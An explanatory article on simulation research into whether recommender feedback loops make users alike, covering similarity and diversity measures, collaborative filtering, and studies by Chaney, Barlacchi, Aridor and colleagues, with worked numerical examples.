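# Can recommenders and AI predictors make people behave alike? Simulations of conformity, filter bubbles and polarisation

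## Users, recommenders and what the models measure

A recommender system is software that uses past behaviour to choose which items, such as films, songs, products or posts, to show each user of a platform. Much of what people consume online reaches them this way. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a simulation toolkit, cites a 2018 YouTube statement that 70% of views came from recommendations, and a 2016 figure of 80% for hours streamed on Netflix.

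A recommender predicts what a person will like and shows it to them, but the person can ignore it. If suggestions alone could make a population behave alike, the effect would have to build up through repetition. The platform records what people choose, retrains the recommender on those choices, and makes new suggestions that shape the next ones. Researchers call this cycle the feedback loop. In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) place it at the centre of a wider process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. They note that librarians and television advertisements steered people too, but that a platform records every suggestion and every response, and can retrain with little human oversight.

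The best-known early worry about personalisation was that it would drive people apart. According to Penguin Random House, Google began customising search results for each user in December 2009. Eli Pariser, the board president of the American advocacy group MoveOn.org, recalled in an interview, The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), that he tried this out with a friend and got almost entirely different results. His book of the same name appeared that year. In the extract printed as Outlook Business' *Cause for Concern*, Pariser described the new filters as "prediction engines" that build a separate universe of information for each person, and called the bubble "a centrifugal force, pulling us apart". He also wrote that the engines extrapolate from what similar people like. The results are therefore less individual than his image of separate universes suggests, since people with similar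 histories get similar lists. The same filters could drive people apart or make them more alike.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell later argued that an algorithm built to maximise clicks does better when its users become more predictable. But predictable users are not necessarily alike. A man who plays only Bach and a neighbour who plays only death metal are both easy to predict, though they have no records in common. Conversely, listeners to a radio station that picks its songs at random all hear the same music, but nobody can predict the next song.

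### One turn of the loop

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop step by step. Its simulated users start with real purchase histories from Amazon or real listening histories from the music service Last.fm. On each simulated day, some users become active. The recommender scores every item for each active user and puts the 20 highest-scoring ones on that user's list.

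Then the user picks. With a probability called the adoption rate, the user takes something from the list, with higher-scoring items more likely. Otherwise the user chooses unaided from a set of items the user knows about: 40% of them popular with everyone, 40% familiar from the user's own history and 20% random items the user has never tried. The chance of picking item $i$ from this set is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{V_j/\tau}}$$

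where $V_i$ is the item's appeal to the user and $\tau$ sets how adventurous the user is. Take two items with appeals of 2 and 1. At $\tau = 1$ the user picks the better one 73% of the time, at $\tau = 0.25$ about 98% of the time, and at very large values the choice is close to a coin toss.

The simulation adds each choice to the user's record. At the end of each month, the recommender retrains on the records, including choices prompted by its own lists, and produces new lists. This cycle repeats 24 times over two simulated years.

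In this design, the list has some influence even on users who never look at it, because their choices depend partly on what is popular, and other users' accepted recommendations affect popularity. The log alone also doesn't show whether someone watched a film because they liked it or because it was at the top of the page. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) calls this problem algorithmic confounding. In the paper's own model, users' preferences never change, so only their behaviour can converge. Models of opinion change let people's views change too, so "people become alike" has a stronger meaning there, that the views themselves converge.

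### Collaborative filtering

Many of the recommenders in these simulations use collaborative filtering, which means recommending to a user what users with similar histories chose. The method needs no information about what the items are. Suppose three people have watched some of five films:

| | Film a | Film b | Film c | Film d | Film e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Ben | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
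| Carla | | | | ✓ | ✓ |

A nearest-neighbour recommender finds the users whose records are most like Ana's and recommends films that they have watched and she has not. A variant compares films instead, and recommends those that tend to share viewers with the films Ana has seen. Matrix factorisation gives each user and each film a short list of numbers, learned so that multiplying a user's numbers by a film's roughly reproduces the ticks in the table. It then uses the same multiplication to score the empty cells.

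"Resemble" needs a measure, and a common one is the Jaccard index, the number of items two users share divided by the number that either has consumed:

$$J(u,v) = \frac{|I_u \cap I_v|}{|I_u \cup I_v|}$$

Ana has seen {a, b, c} and Ben {b, c, d}. They share two films out of four, so their index is 0.5. Ben and Carla share one of four, which gives 0.25, and Ana and Carla share nothing. The average over the three pairs is 0.25. Researchers use that average to measure homogenisation, which means that different users' choices become more similar.

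A nearest-neighbour recommender now suggests a film to each of the three users, and all three accept. Ana's nearest neighbour is Ben, so she gets film d, and Ben gets film a from Ana. Carla's nearest neighbour is also Ben, so she gets b or c. Ana's and Ben's records are now identical, and the average index has risen from 0.25 to 0.60.

Most of that jump would have happened without the recommender. If each of the three had picked an unseen film at random, the average would have been about 0.54, because people choosing from only five films overlap more as they watch more of them. The recommender added 0.06. This overlap is weaker in real catalogues, which are far larger, but a rise in similarity over time is still little evidence of a recommender's effect unless it is compared with what would have happened without one.

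### Why researchers simulate

That comparison requires observing the same population over the same months, with and without the recommender, which is possible in a simulation but not on a real platform. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, Koley and Digrajkar (2025) give this as an advantage of their artificial social network. They can run it from identical starting conditions with recommendations on or off, or switch them on at different times.

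Platforms run randomised experiments on their users, but *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 articles, reports that they restrict outsiders' access to the results. Even with full access, researchers could not treat the control group as a sample of a world without the recommender, because its members see what treated users share and buy what treated users have made popular. Observational data have other gaps. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, the usual datasets record what users chose but omit the recommendations they saw beforehand, and platforms do not disclose how often they retrain their recommenders.

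The usual tool is the agent-based model, a simulation in which many individual agents follow stated rules and the researcher observes the outcome for the whole population. Thomas Schelling's work on racial segregation, about fifty years before *T-RECS*, was one of the first examples in the social sciences. Agent-based models appeal to researchers because population-level patterns can surprise the person who wrote the rules. *Agent-Based Modeling* (Bonabeau, 2002) illustrates this with a party game for 10 to 40 people. Each person silently picks two others, A and B, and moves so as to keep A between themselves and B. People mill about without any pattern. The rule is then changed slightly, so that each person tries to stay between A and B, and almost immediately everyone ends up in a tight knot, though no one was trying to gather.

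The game also shows the method's weakness. If such a small rule change makes the difference between milling and collapse, a simulated population may converge because of a detail the modeller chose for convenience. Bonabeau warned that people misuse agent-based models because they are easy to program. A simulation can show that certain rules are enough to produce an outcome, but finding out whether people follow those rules requires data on people.

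### Outcomes that people confuse

Homogenisation means that people in a population become more alike. A filter bubble, as researchers mostly use the term, is the narrowing of what one user sees or consumes to what fits that user's past behaviour. Polarisation means that opinions in a population move into separate, distant groups. Conformity is the process in which a person shifts towards what others do or what a system suggests. It can produce homogenisation, but people can also become more alike without deferring to anyone, as when two strangers each choose the top film on a list because it suits them. Conformity can also contribute to polarisation when people adjust to their own side.

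Researchers often use these terms more loosely. Pappalardo and colleagues refer to at least twelve definitions of polarisation. Lucherini and colleagues reviewed 15 simulation studies and found that each study on filter bubbles had its own definition of the term and its own metrics. They list the study by Chaney and colleagues under filter bubbles, although its title describes an increase in homogeneity.

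In a hypothetical population of 100, fifty people have read only the same ten left-wing authors, and the other fifty have read only the same ten right-wing authors. The Jaccard index is 1 for every pair within a camp and 0 for every pair across camps. The population's reading is as polarised as it could be, every reader is in a filter bubble, and the average index over all pairs is 0.49. The average would be almost the same in a population without camps, where everyone has read ten authors and any two people have about two thirds of them in common.

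One remedy is to compute the index over more than one kind of pair. Chaney and colleagues pair each user once with the most similar other user and once with a random one. In the two-camp population, the similar pairs score 1 and the random pairs about 0.5, and this gap shows that the population is split.

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, take a different route. They give every item a position on a numerical genre scale and compute two quantities. Inter-user diversity is how much users differ from one another: the variance, across users, of each user's average genre. Intra-user diversity is how varied one user's own consumption is: the variance of the genres within each user's history, averaged over all users. They define the filter bubble effect as inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity. Four listeners who play two songs each, on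 a scale from 0 to 10, are enough to see how it behaves:

| What the four listeners play | Inter-user diversity | Intra-user diversity | Filter bubble effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two play songs at 1 and 3, two at 7 and 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| All play songs at 4 and 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All play songs at 1 and 9 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Two play songs at 0 and 6, two at 4 and 10 | 4 | 9 | 0.44 |

The top row is the two-camp case. Anwar and colleagues regard homogenisation as strongest when both kinds of diversity are low, as in the second row, where everyone is in the same narrow middle range. Their account and the Jaccard index can disagree about the third row. If the four listeners play the same two songs, their Jaccard index is 1, but Anwar and colleagues would count them as barely homogenised because each of them ranges so widely. Results on collaborative filtering depend partly on which measure is used.

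### Inequality and spread

The remaining two measures describe how a quantity is distributed. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all items get equal shares of consumption, towards 1, when a single item takes everything:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |w_i - w_j|}{2n^2\bar{w}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of times people consumed item $i$, $n$ is the number of items and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the $w_i$. Four songs with five plays each have a Gini coefficient of 0. If one of the four gets all twenty plays, the coefficient is 0.75, and if one song in a catalogue of a thousand gets all the plays, it is 0.999. Barlacchi and colleagues apply the formula both to the whole catalogue and to the plays within each user's own history. The coefficient can fall within users' histories but rise for the catalogue if people spread their own listening more evenly while the hits take a growing share of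 all plays.

Entropy measures how hard the next item is to guess:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of genre or item $i$. A listener who divides the time equally among four genres has an entropy of 2 bits, and one who never leaves a single genre has 0. Koley and Digrajkar treat a fall in the entropy of the topics users see as one sign of an echo chamber, an environment that reinforces opinions within a group.

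Entropy can also measure the difference between predictability and uniformity. The Bach listener and the metal listener each have a genre entropy of 0, so the genre they will play is fully predictable. Pooling their plays in equal parts gives an entropy of 1 bit. The gap between the pooled entropy and the individual average comes entirely from the difference between the two people, and it is zero only when everyone divides their listening in the same way. For the radio audience, which hears songs drawn at random from a set of 100, individual and pooled entropy are both about 6.6 bits.

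## How retraining on its own recommendations makes users alike

Suppose half of a platform's users prefer item A and half prefer item B. Without a recommender, everyone picks their favourite, so each item gets 50% of choices, and an A-lover and a B-lover never pick the same thing. Now suppose the platform adds a recommender that always shows A, and users accept its suggestion with probability 0.5. The A-lovers still always pick A, but the B-lovers now pick it half the time. A's share rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, and an A-lover and a B-lover now agree half the time.

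Nobody's taste has changed. Each choice a B-lover makes is now a coin toss, so B-lovers are harder to predict, and two of them agree only half the time instead of every time. Agreement across all pairs of users still rises, from 50% to 62.5%.

Retraining can lock this in. Suppose the recommender shows everyone whichever item led last month, and A first gets ahead by chance, with 51 picks to 49. A month later A has 75% of the picks. The recommender retrains on that log, in which A leads by three to one, and shows A again. If B had been one pick ahead at the start, B would have the 75%. More generally, if a share $b$ of users prefers B and users accept with probability $\eta$, A's share is

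$$1 - b(1-\eta)$$

At $\eta = 0.5$, A gets 55% of choices and keeps its place on the page even if 90% of users prefer B. At $\eta = 0.2$, A loses the lead if more than 62.5% of users prefer B.

The lock-in depends on the recommender showing only the leading item. If it instead showed A in proportion to its share of last month's picks, A's accidental lead would shrink, with its share falling from 75% to 62.5%, then to about 56%, and on towards 50%. A recommender that could tell the two groups apart and showed each its own favourite would not change what they pick. So a recommender's effect on how alike users become should depend on how strongly it favours the most popular item and how well it distinguishes between users.

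Researchers first studied this path dependence as a question about sales. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) tried to reconcile the common belief that recommenders help people discover new products with the equally common belief that they only reinforce the popularity of hits. It combined a mathematical model with simulations of working recommenders.

### Training once and training repeatedly

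Chaney and colleagues built the simulation that put retraining itself to the test. Each of their 100 users has fixed tastes over 20 attributes, and each item has a fixed mix of the same attributes. The better the two match, the more the user tends to get out of the item, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten new items arrive at every step. Each user consumes exactly one item per step and never the same one twice, choosing the item $i$ with the highest value of

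$$n_i^{-0.8} \cdot P_{ui}$$

where $n_i$ is the item's place in the recommended order and $P_{ui}$ is the part of its value that user $u$ can foresee. An item in tenth place has to appeal to the user 6.3 times as much as the item in first place to win.

Users in the model foresee 98% of an item's value on average, so they have little to learn from a recommender, and a poor ranking mostly draws them away from items they would otherwise have picked. This makes the model a hard test of whether recommendations benefit users.

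The simulation compares four working recommenders: popularity, content filtering, social filtering and matrix factorisation. The popularity recommender gives everyone the same list of the most consumed items. Content filtering matches items' attributes to a profile learned from the user's record. Social filtering suggests what a user's contacts have consumed, and because the simulation links people with similar tastes, it behaves much like nearest-neighbour collaborative filtering. The simulation also includes two recommenders for comparison: one that orders items randomly, and an "ideal" one that ranks them by their true value to each user, which no real platform knows.

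Some overlap is desirable, because two people with the same tastes should end up with many of the same items. To measure only the excess, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user the recommender treated as most similar, computed the pair's Jaccard index, and subtracted the index the same pair reached under ideal recommendations. A result above zero means that the two users' items overlap more than their tastes justify.

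The simulation used two training schedules. In the first, users saw only new items in random order for 50 steps, the recommender trained once, and the simulation ran for another 50 steps. Similarity rose slightly above the ideal level after training and then returned to it. In the second, the recommender trained after ten steps and again at each of the remaining 90. Every recommender except the random one pushed similarity above the ideal level, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in what users got from their choices.

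With randomly paired users, the popularity recommender raised similarity the most. Matrix factorisation and social filtering came next, at about the same level, and content filtering raised it least, though still above the ideal. The whole population had therefore become more alike, as well as each user and their nearest neighbour. (Anwar and colleagues, using their own measure of diversity, later got the reverse result for collaborative filtering.)

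However, the two schedules differ in two ways besides retraining, and either could explain part of the gap between them. A recommender that trains once can only suggest items that existed when it trained, and since users never repeat an item, it has fewer good suggestions left over time. Users on the second schedule also spend 90 steps with a trained recommender instead of 50.

The recommendations served some users worse than others. Those who got less from their choices than they would have under ideal recommendations had generally also become more like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that these users have minority tastes, which a model with only a few numbers per user describes badly, so they get recommendations that suit the closest large group. On this account, complaints about a "tyranny of the majority" and about niche echo chambers may have the same cause, a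 recommender that relies too heavily on what it has already learned.

Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users alike to a similar degree, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items, so similarity between users did not determine inequality between items.

### A replication from the published description

Lucherini and colleagues rebuilt this simulation in their T-RECS toolkit from the published description, without asking for the original code. They ran 400 trials per recommender, compared with ten in the original, and used a different version of matrix factorisation. Their results reproduced the main pattern, though the curves did not match exactly. Similarity rose far more when recommenders were trained repeatedly than when they were trained once, and random recommendations stayed close to the ideal level. With a single training, similarity under most recommenders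 rose at first, then fell or rose more slowly.

The description left gaps, such as whether a new item, once mixed into a user's list, stayed there at later steps. Lucherini and colleagues report that such details were critical, and that they ruled out many possible versions before choosing the one whose results were most similar to the original. The replication shows that the published rules can produce the published result. It is weaker evidence that the result holds under small changes to the rules, because the team used that result to choose between versions.

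Lucherini and colleagues then added creators who shift their output towards whatever users consumed at the previous step, whereas new items in the original simulation come from a fixed distribution. Each creator's range narrowed over time under every recommender, including the random one, and narrowed most under social filtering and popularity. Two loyal audiences could become more alike without ever sharing an item if their favourite creators drifted towards each other, but the Jaccard index would stay at zero. They therefore switched to the average distance between the items that pairs of users consume. They conclude that users became more alike, but they also report that this distance increased, which by their own definition would mean that users had moved apart.

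### Which recommenders raise similarity

Chaney's users and items are synthetic, but newer simulations start from records of real behaviour and compare more recommenders. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers in 1,561 product categories for *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. Each category counts as one item, so two customers who both buy vitamins have bought the same item. After a six-month start-up period, the simulation ran for 24 months, and the recommenders retrained each month on recent purchases. The adoption rate ranged from 0 to 1.

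Four months later, Barlacchi and colleagues, largely the same team, published another paper, covering 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm listeners. The previous section describes its monthly loop. In the first year, they retrained eight recommenders on everything recorded so far. From the second year, they used the latest twelve months plus the start-up data. They again varied the adoption rate from 0 to 1.

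*The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) describes a third simulation, of the places people visit in a city. It starts from the check-ins of 1,083 New Yorkers on the location service Foursquare. The simulation takes the kind of place each person visits next, such as a restaurant, from the real record. It then chooses the specific place, either from a recommender's list or with a standard model of human movement in which people mostly return to familiar places and sometimes explore.

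The table shows how similarity between users changed as adoption went from none to full.

| Data | Largest rise in similarity | Weak effect, no change or a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 simulation | LightGCN (up 110%) and MultiVAE; smaller rises for BPR and SpectralCF | ItemKNN (slight fall), NeuMF (down by up to 33%) |
| Amazon, 2026 simulation | SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 (all more than doubled) | The other five recommenders |
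| Last.fm, 2026 simulation | DCN-V2 (at most about 15%) | ItemKNN (slight fall) |
| New York venues | MultiVAE | ItemKNN (no trend) |

ItemKNN is a nearest-neighbour recommender that compares items. BPR is matrix factorisation trained to rank items, and NeuMF combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. LightGCN and SpectralCF use the network of links between users and items. MultiVAE compresses each user's record and rebuilds it to fill in the gaps. DCN-V2 also uses facts about the users and products.

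In the 2025 simulation, LightGCN at full adoption recommended only the 20 most popular categories. Its users were in much the same position as the B-lovers at the start of this section, because a sophisticated personalised system ended up recommending the bestsellers to everyone. Sales of categories below twentieth place stayed at their level in the start-up data.

In the 2026 paper's Amazon data, the three recommenders that more than doubled similarity were also the three that drew on the fewest items in accuracy tests run before the loop began. Item coverage, the share of the catalogue that appears in anybody's recommendations, was 1.7% for SpectralCF (about 25 of 1,448 items), 4.1% for DCN-V2 and 7.5% for BPR. For the other five recommenders, it ranged from 39% to 71%. On Last.fm, SpectralCF covered 57% of the catalogue and was no longer among the strong homogenisers, while DCN-V2 had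 the lowest coverage and produced the largest rise in similarity. Eight recommenders on two datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the toy case, and a platform could check coverage before deploying a recommender.

The same algorithm can affect users differently from study to study. SpectralCF and BPR had moderate effects on Amazon customers in 2025 and the strongest effects in 2026. The two studies used different samples, settings and training windows. A recommender's accuracy also doesn't predict whether it will make users more alike. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the 2025 simulation, was the only one that made users less alike. BPR came third out of eight in the 2026 accuracy tests on Amazon data, and it more than doubled similarity between users.

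The Last.fm results are milder partly because the simulation has 9,254 artists for 366 listeners, so any two people start with few artists in common. The Jaccard index also counts only whether someone has ever played an artist, not how often. On Last.fm, the most popular music gained plays almost entirely from people who already listened to it, and those plays don't change the index. On Amazon, the leading products gained new buyers. In one example under SpectralCF, coffee had 36% more purchases at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets had 86% fewer.

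### The diversity paradox

A recommender can widen the range of things each person consumes while narrowing the range consumed by the population as a whole. Researchers now call this combination the diversity paradox. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022), a survey, gives the example of a shop that recommends the same five very different bestsellers to everyone. Each customer gets a varied list, but the shop sells only five products. Fleder and Hosanagar had already written in a 2007 working paper that recommenders can push each person towards new products but often push similar people towards the same ones.

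The simulations of 2025 and 2026 measure diversity with two Gini coefficients, an individual one for each user's record and a collective one for the whole catalogue. A higher coefficient means less diversity. In the 2025 Amazon simulation, going from no adoption to full adoption lowered the average individual coefficient under every recommender, by 11% with LightGCN and by 35% with NeuMF. The collective coefficient rose for most recommenders, by up to 28% with LightGCN. NeuMF was the exception, because collective diversity fell at first as adoption increased but was back at about its starting level at full adoption. Medium and heavy buyers accounted for nearly all of the individual change, and the coefficients of the lightest tenth of buyers hardly changed.

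Mauro and colleagues found the same split in New York. With MultiVAE at full adoption, the individual coefficient fell from about 0.2 to 0.09, while the collective one rose by about 47%, to 0.7. The most popular tenth of venues accounted for 33% of all links between people and places in the original data, and for 57% of simulated visits to places that were new to the person. A comparison with first visits made without recommendations would be more convincing, since the 33% covers every place people went, new or familiar. Still, as each person went to more places, similarity between users rose too, at least among the 50 most active people at the 50 busiest venues, where Mauro and colleagues measured it. Under ItemKNN, by contrast, the collective coefficient fell by about 7% and similarity showed no trend.

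In these results, the coefficient for "individual diversity" measures how evenly people spread their consumption over the items they have consumed, not how many items there are. Someone who buys coffee twice and vitamins twice scores 0, which means perfectly even. Someone who buys coffee six times and four other products once each scores 0.4, and so counts as less diverse despite buying five products instead of two. In the 2026 paper, Barlacchi and colleagues point out that SpectralCF's apparent gain in individual diversity on Last.fm came from listeners dividing their time differently among artists they already played.

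That paper also argues that the paradox comes largely from how researchers have compared results, and its abstract calls the apparent increases in individual diversity "illusory". Earlier work compared high and low adoption at the end of a simulation. In that comparison, more adoption does go with more individual diversity, mildly on Amazon and sharply on Last.fm. But when the team fixed the adoption rate and followed users through the 24 months, individual diversity fell month after month, with every recommender and in both datasets. Higher adoption gave users a more varied starting point but did not stop the decline.

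The observation is useful, but the conclusion goes too far. In a hypothetical example, the individual coefficient rises over two years from 0.40 to 0.60 without a recommender and from 0.30 to 0.50 with one. People's consumption narrows in both worlds, yet it ends up more varied in the world with the recommender. Measuring the recommender's effect requires comparing the two worlds at the same date, which the paper calls the static comparison, because the trend within one world combines that effect with everything else that happens over the two years.

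Barlacchi and colleagues report that diversity declines at every adoption rate they tested, including zero. If it falls even when nobody takes a recommendation, recommendations cannot be the whole cause. The model's rules suggest another cause. When users choose unaided, 40% of their options are things they already consume most, so their favourites gain a larger lead as the records grow. The time trends refute the idea that recommendations make a person's consumption ever more varied, but the paradox still holds as a difference between using a recommender and not using one.

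The same caution applies to similarity between users. On Amazon, similarity rose over the 24 months at every adoption rate, but another 40% of the options for unaided choice are items popular with everyone, which would make users more alike even without a recommender. The recommender's own effect is the difference between adoption rates, and higher adoption produced higher similarity. On Last.fm, average similarity across all eight recommenders was slightly lower at higher adoption.

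### How much of the effect comes from retraining

These newer simulations all retrain their recommenders, but most include no run without retraining, so they show what recommenders do within a loop but little about what retraining adds. In 2025, Barlacchi and colleagues listed retraining frequency among the questions they had yet to study. Mauro and colleagues compared daily and weekly retraining for MultiVAE and found similar results, with somewhat stronger effects under the weekly schedule. They attribute the difference to an outdated model having more time to amplify old biases. If more frequent retraining always made people more alike, the daily schedule should have had the stronger effect. The evidence that retraining itself makes users more alike therefore still comes mainly from Chaney and colleagues and the replication of their work.

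*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) simulates the loop for 50 rounds on four datasets of films, music and consumer products. In every round, each user picks one item at random from a personal list of 30 recommendations, and the recommender then retrains. Because users choose only from recommendations, the design is an extreme case of full adoption. Nearly every algorithm concentrated its recommendations on fewer items over time. NeuMF was again the exception, steadily increasing diversity on the smallest dataset. MultiVAE, which had one of the strongest homogenising effects on Amazon and in New York, covered much of the catalogue here and showed comparatively little concentration.

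They also tested two ways of reordering the recommender's lists. One moves less popular items up, and the other matches the mix of popular and obscure items to the user's own history. On a dataset of about 570,000 film ratings, both reduced the bias towards popular items throughout the 50 rounds, provided that the reordering was given a large weight. On data from the review site Epinions, where users had rated a much smaller share of the catalogue, the benefit was sometimes slight. These tests measured how much exposure items received, and spreading exposure more fairly does not necessarily make users less alike. Chaney and colleagues had instead reweighted the recorded choices used for training, to correct for the influence of earlier recommendations. In a preliminary test with repeated training, this made users less alike and increased the benefit they got from their choices.

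## Why collaborative filtering may homogenise less than expected

Comparing people with and without a recommender requires a model of what they do without one. In the Amazon and Last.fm simulations, people who never took a recommendation still returned to their own favourites and to popular items, because the modellers wrote those habits into the rules. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, instead derived behaviour without recommendations from an economic theory of choice under uncertainty. In their model, people who get no recommendations narrow their choices, and recommendations partly reverse that narrowing.

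### What people choose when left alone

The model places 200 items in a circle, with similar items next to each other. Each user consumes 20 of them, one at a time and never the same one twice. The value of item $n$ to user $i$ is

$$x_{i,n} = v_{i,n} + \beta v_n$$

Here $v_{i,n}$ is the user's personal taste for the item, and $v_n$ is its common value to all users, which can be thought of as quality. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the common value matters. If $\beta$ is 0, other people's experience of a film doesn't help predict one's own, and if it is large, everyone ranks the films in nearly the same order.

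Users find out what an item is worth to them only by consuming it. Until then they have an estimate and some uncertainty about it. Each experience also tells them something about similar items, to a degree set by a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The values of neighbouring items have a correlation of $\rho$, those of items two steps apart $\rho^2$, and so on. At each step, the user takes the untried item with the highest

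$$\mu_n - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sigma_n^2$$

where $\mu_n$ is the value the user expects, $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of that estimate and $\gamma$ is the user's aversion to risk. A risk-averse user prefers a film that is sure to be decent to one that could be wonderful or dreadful, even if both are equally good on average.

Aridor and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a circle of four items, numbered 0 to 3. The user expects a value of 0 from each, with a variance of 1, and $\rho$ is 0.5. She tries item 0 and gets a value of 0.5. Her estimate for its neighbours, items 1 and 3, rises to 0.25, and their variance falls to 0.75. For item 2, on the far side, the estimate rises only to 0.125 and the variance falls to about 0.94. The neighbours now look better and less risky than item 2, so she stays close to the item she has tried.

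If item 0 was a disappointment, worth −0.5, she expects −0.25 from its neighbours and −0.125 from item 2. If she doesn't mind risk, she chooses item 2, on the far side. But she is less uncertain about the neighbours, so if her $\gamma$ is above 4/3 she chooses one of them, even though she has just disliked a similar film. At $\gamma = 2$, for example, the neighbours score −1.00 and item 2 scores −1.06.

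The full simulation compares three regimes. With no recommendation, users have only their own estimates and experience. With recommendation, they also learn the common value of every item and combine it with what they believe about their own tastes. With an "oracle", they know exactly what each item is worth to them and always choose the best remaining item. Aridor and colleagues simulated 100 populations of 100 users for each combination of settings.

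When $\rho$ was 0, users in all three regimes ranged equally widely, since liking one item was no reason to try its neighbours. When $\rho$ was positive, unaided users moved shorter and shorter distances from one item to the next, users with the oracle moved further and further, and users with recommendations fell in between. Unaided users also had the least varied histories overall, and the gap widened as $\rho$ or risk aversion rose.

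The order was different for similarity between users. The average Jaccard index was highest with recommendation, lower with the oracle and lowest with no recommendation. Recommendations therefore widened each person's range but made different people's choices more alike, a combination researchers call the diversity paradox. Here it arises without any retraining, because everyone receives the same information about which items are good.

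### How much similarity is right

Users with the oracle make the best possible choices, and they still overlap more than unaided users do. A small example shows why. Dora and Emil each watch two of four films:

| | Film a | Film b | Film c | Film d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora's taste | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Emil's taste | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Common value | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If $\beta$ is 0, only taste counts. Dora's best films are a and b, Emil's are c and d, and their Jaccard index is 0. If $\beta$ is 1, film c is worth 4 to Dora and 5 to Emil, so both should watch it. Dora's best pair becomes a and c, and the index rises to 1/3. If $\beta$ is 5, both should watch b and c, and the index is 1. Neither person's taste changes across the three cases. The best level of similarity depends on how much the films differ in quality and how much people care about quality.

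People's choices can overlap less or more than is ideal. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and Dora and Emil know their own tastes but have heard nothing about quality. They share no films, and Dora misses one of her favourites. If instead they hear how good each film is but don't know their own tastes, both choose b and c. Their index is then 1, three times the ideal, and Emil misses film d, which he would have loved. The recommender in the model likewise shows users what an item is worth to people in general, but not how far their own taste will depart from that, so they rely too much on the shared information.

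The users were still better off with recommendations, though the gain shrank as $\rho$ rose because people then learned more from their own experience. Variety did not reliably indicate how well they did. Among users without recommendations or risk aversion, those with the most varied histories tended to get less from their choices, because disappointment led them to try something different.

Aridor and colleagues judge individual recommendations by the same comparison. Someone who just enjoyed *John Wick* will probably enjoy the sequel, but would probably watch it anyway, so an accurate recommendation can be almost useless. To find the useful ones, a platform would have to ask people what they expect of films they haven't seen. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) collects such expectations from users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site run by researchers at the University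 of Minnesota.

The model was designed to explain a 2014 finding by Tien Nguyen and colleagues that even MovieLens users who did not follow the site's recommendations watched an increasingly narrow range of films. Fitting this pattern is therefore weak support for the model. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a better test, a field experiment on the same site that examined whether people behave as the model assumes.

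For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers took the 750 films that the site would have recommended most strongly and divided them at random into three groups. For six months, the site recommended films only from the first group. The researchers asked users what they expected of films in the first and second groups, but neither recommended nor asked about films in the third. Users watched 1.2% of the films in the third group. Asking about a film raised that share by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it raised the share by 1.8 points, so recommendations did much more than draw attention to a film.

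Users were more likely to watch films they expected to like and films they felt sure about, as risk aversion would predict. When they were unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their estimate towards the site's prediction. Their beliefs about similar films were correlated, and there was some evidence that watching a film changed what they expected of others like it. The experiment supports the model's main assumptions, but it did not test whether together they narrow the range of films people watch.

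Two simplifications limit how well the model applies to collaborative filtering. Its users never try something just to learn whether they like that kind of thing. Without recommendations, people who did would narrow their choices less than the model's users do. The model's recommender also starts with the true common values, whereas a real one has to estimate them from people's choices, which its own earlier suggestions may have influenced.

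### Which users to compare

Chaney and colleagues' result does include that loop, but part of the result depends on their choice to pair each user with the person the recommender currently treated as most similar. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports that when the Princeton group behind T-RECS rebuilt the simulation, they at first misread the description and paired users by their true tastes, which changed one line of code among hundreds.

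With the original pairing, matrix factorisation and content filtering made users more alike than ideal recommendations did, but with that line changed, they made users less alike.

Four listeners, two jazz fans and two folk fans, are enough to reproduce the reversal. Albums a and b are jazz, c and d are folk, and each listener plays two albums. The recommender has wrongly grouped the first jazz fan with the first folk fan, and the second jazz fan with the second folk fan, perhaps because their early choices coincided.

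| | Under ideal recommendations | Under the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz fan 1 | a, b | a, c |
| Jazz fan 2 | a, b | b, d |
| Folk fan 1 | c, d | a, c |
| Folk fan 2 | c, d | b, d |

The recommender pairs each jazz fan with a folk fan. The Jaccard index for these pairs is 1, where ideal recommendations would give 0, so the recommender appears to have made people much more alike. If listeners are instead paired by true taste, with the two jazz fans together and the two folk fans together, the index is 0 where the ideal is 1, so the same recommender appears to have made people less alike. Over all six possible pairs, the average index is 1/3 under both the recommender and ideal recommendations, so the recommender has not changed how alike the four listeners are as a group.

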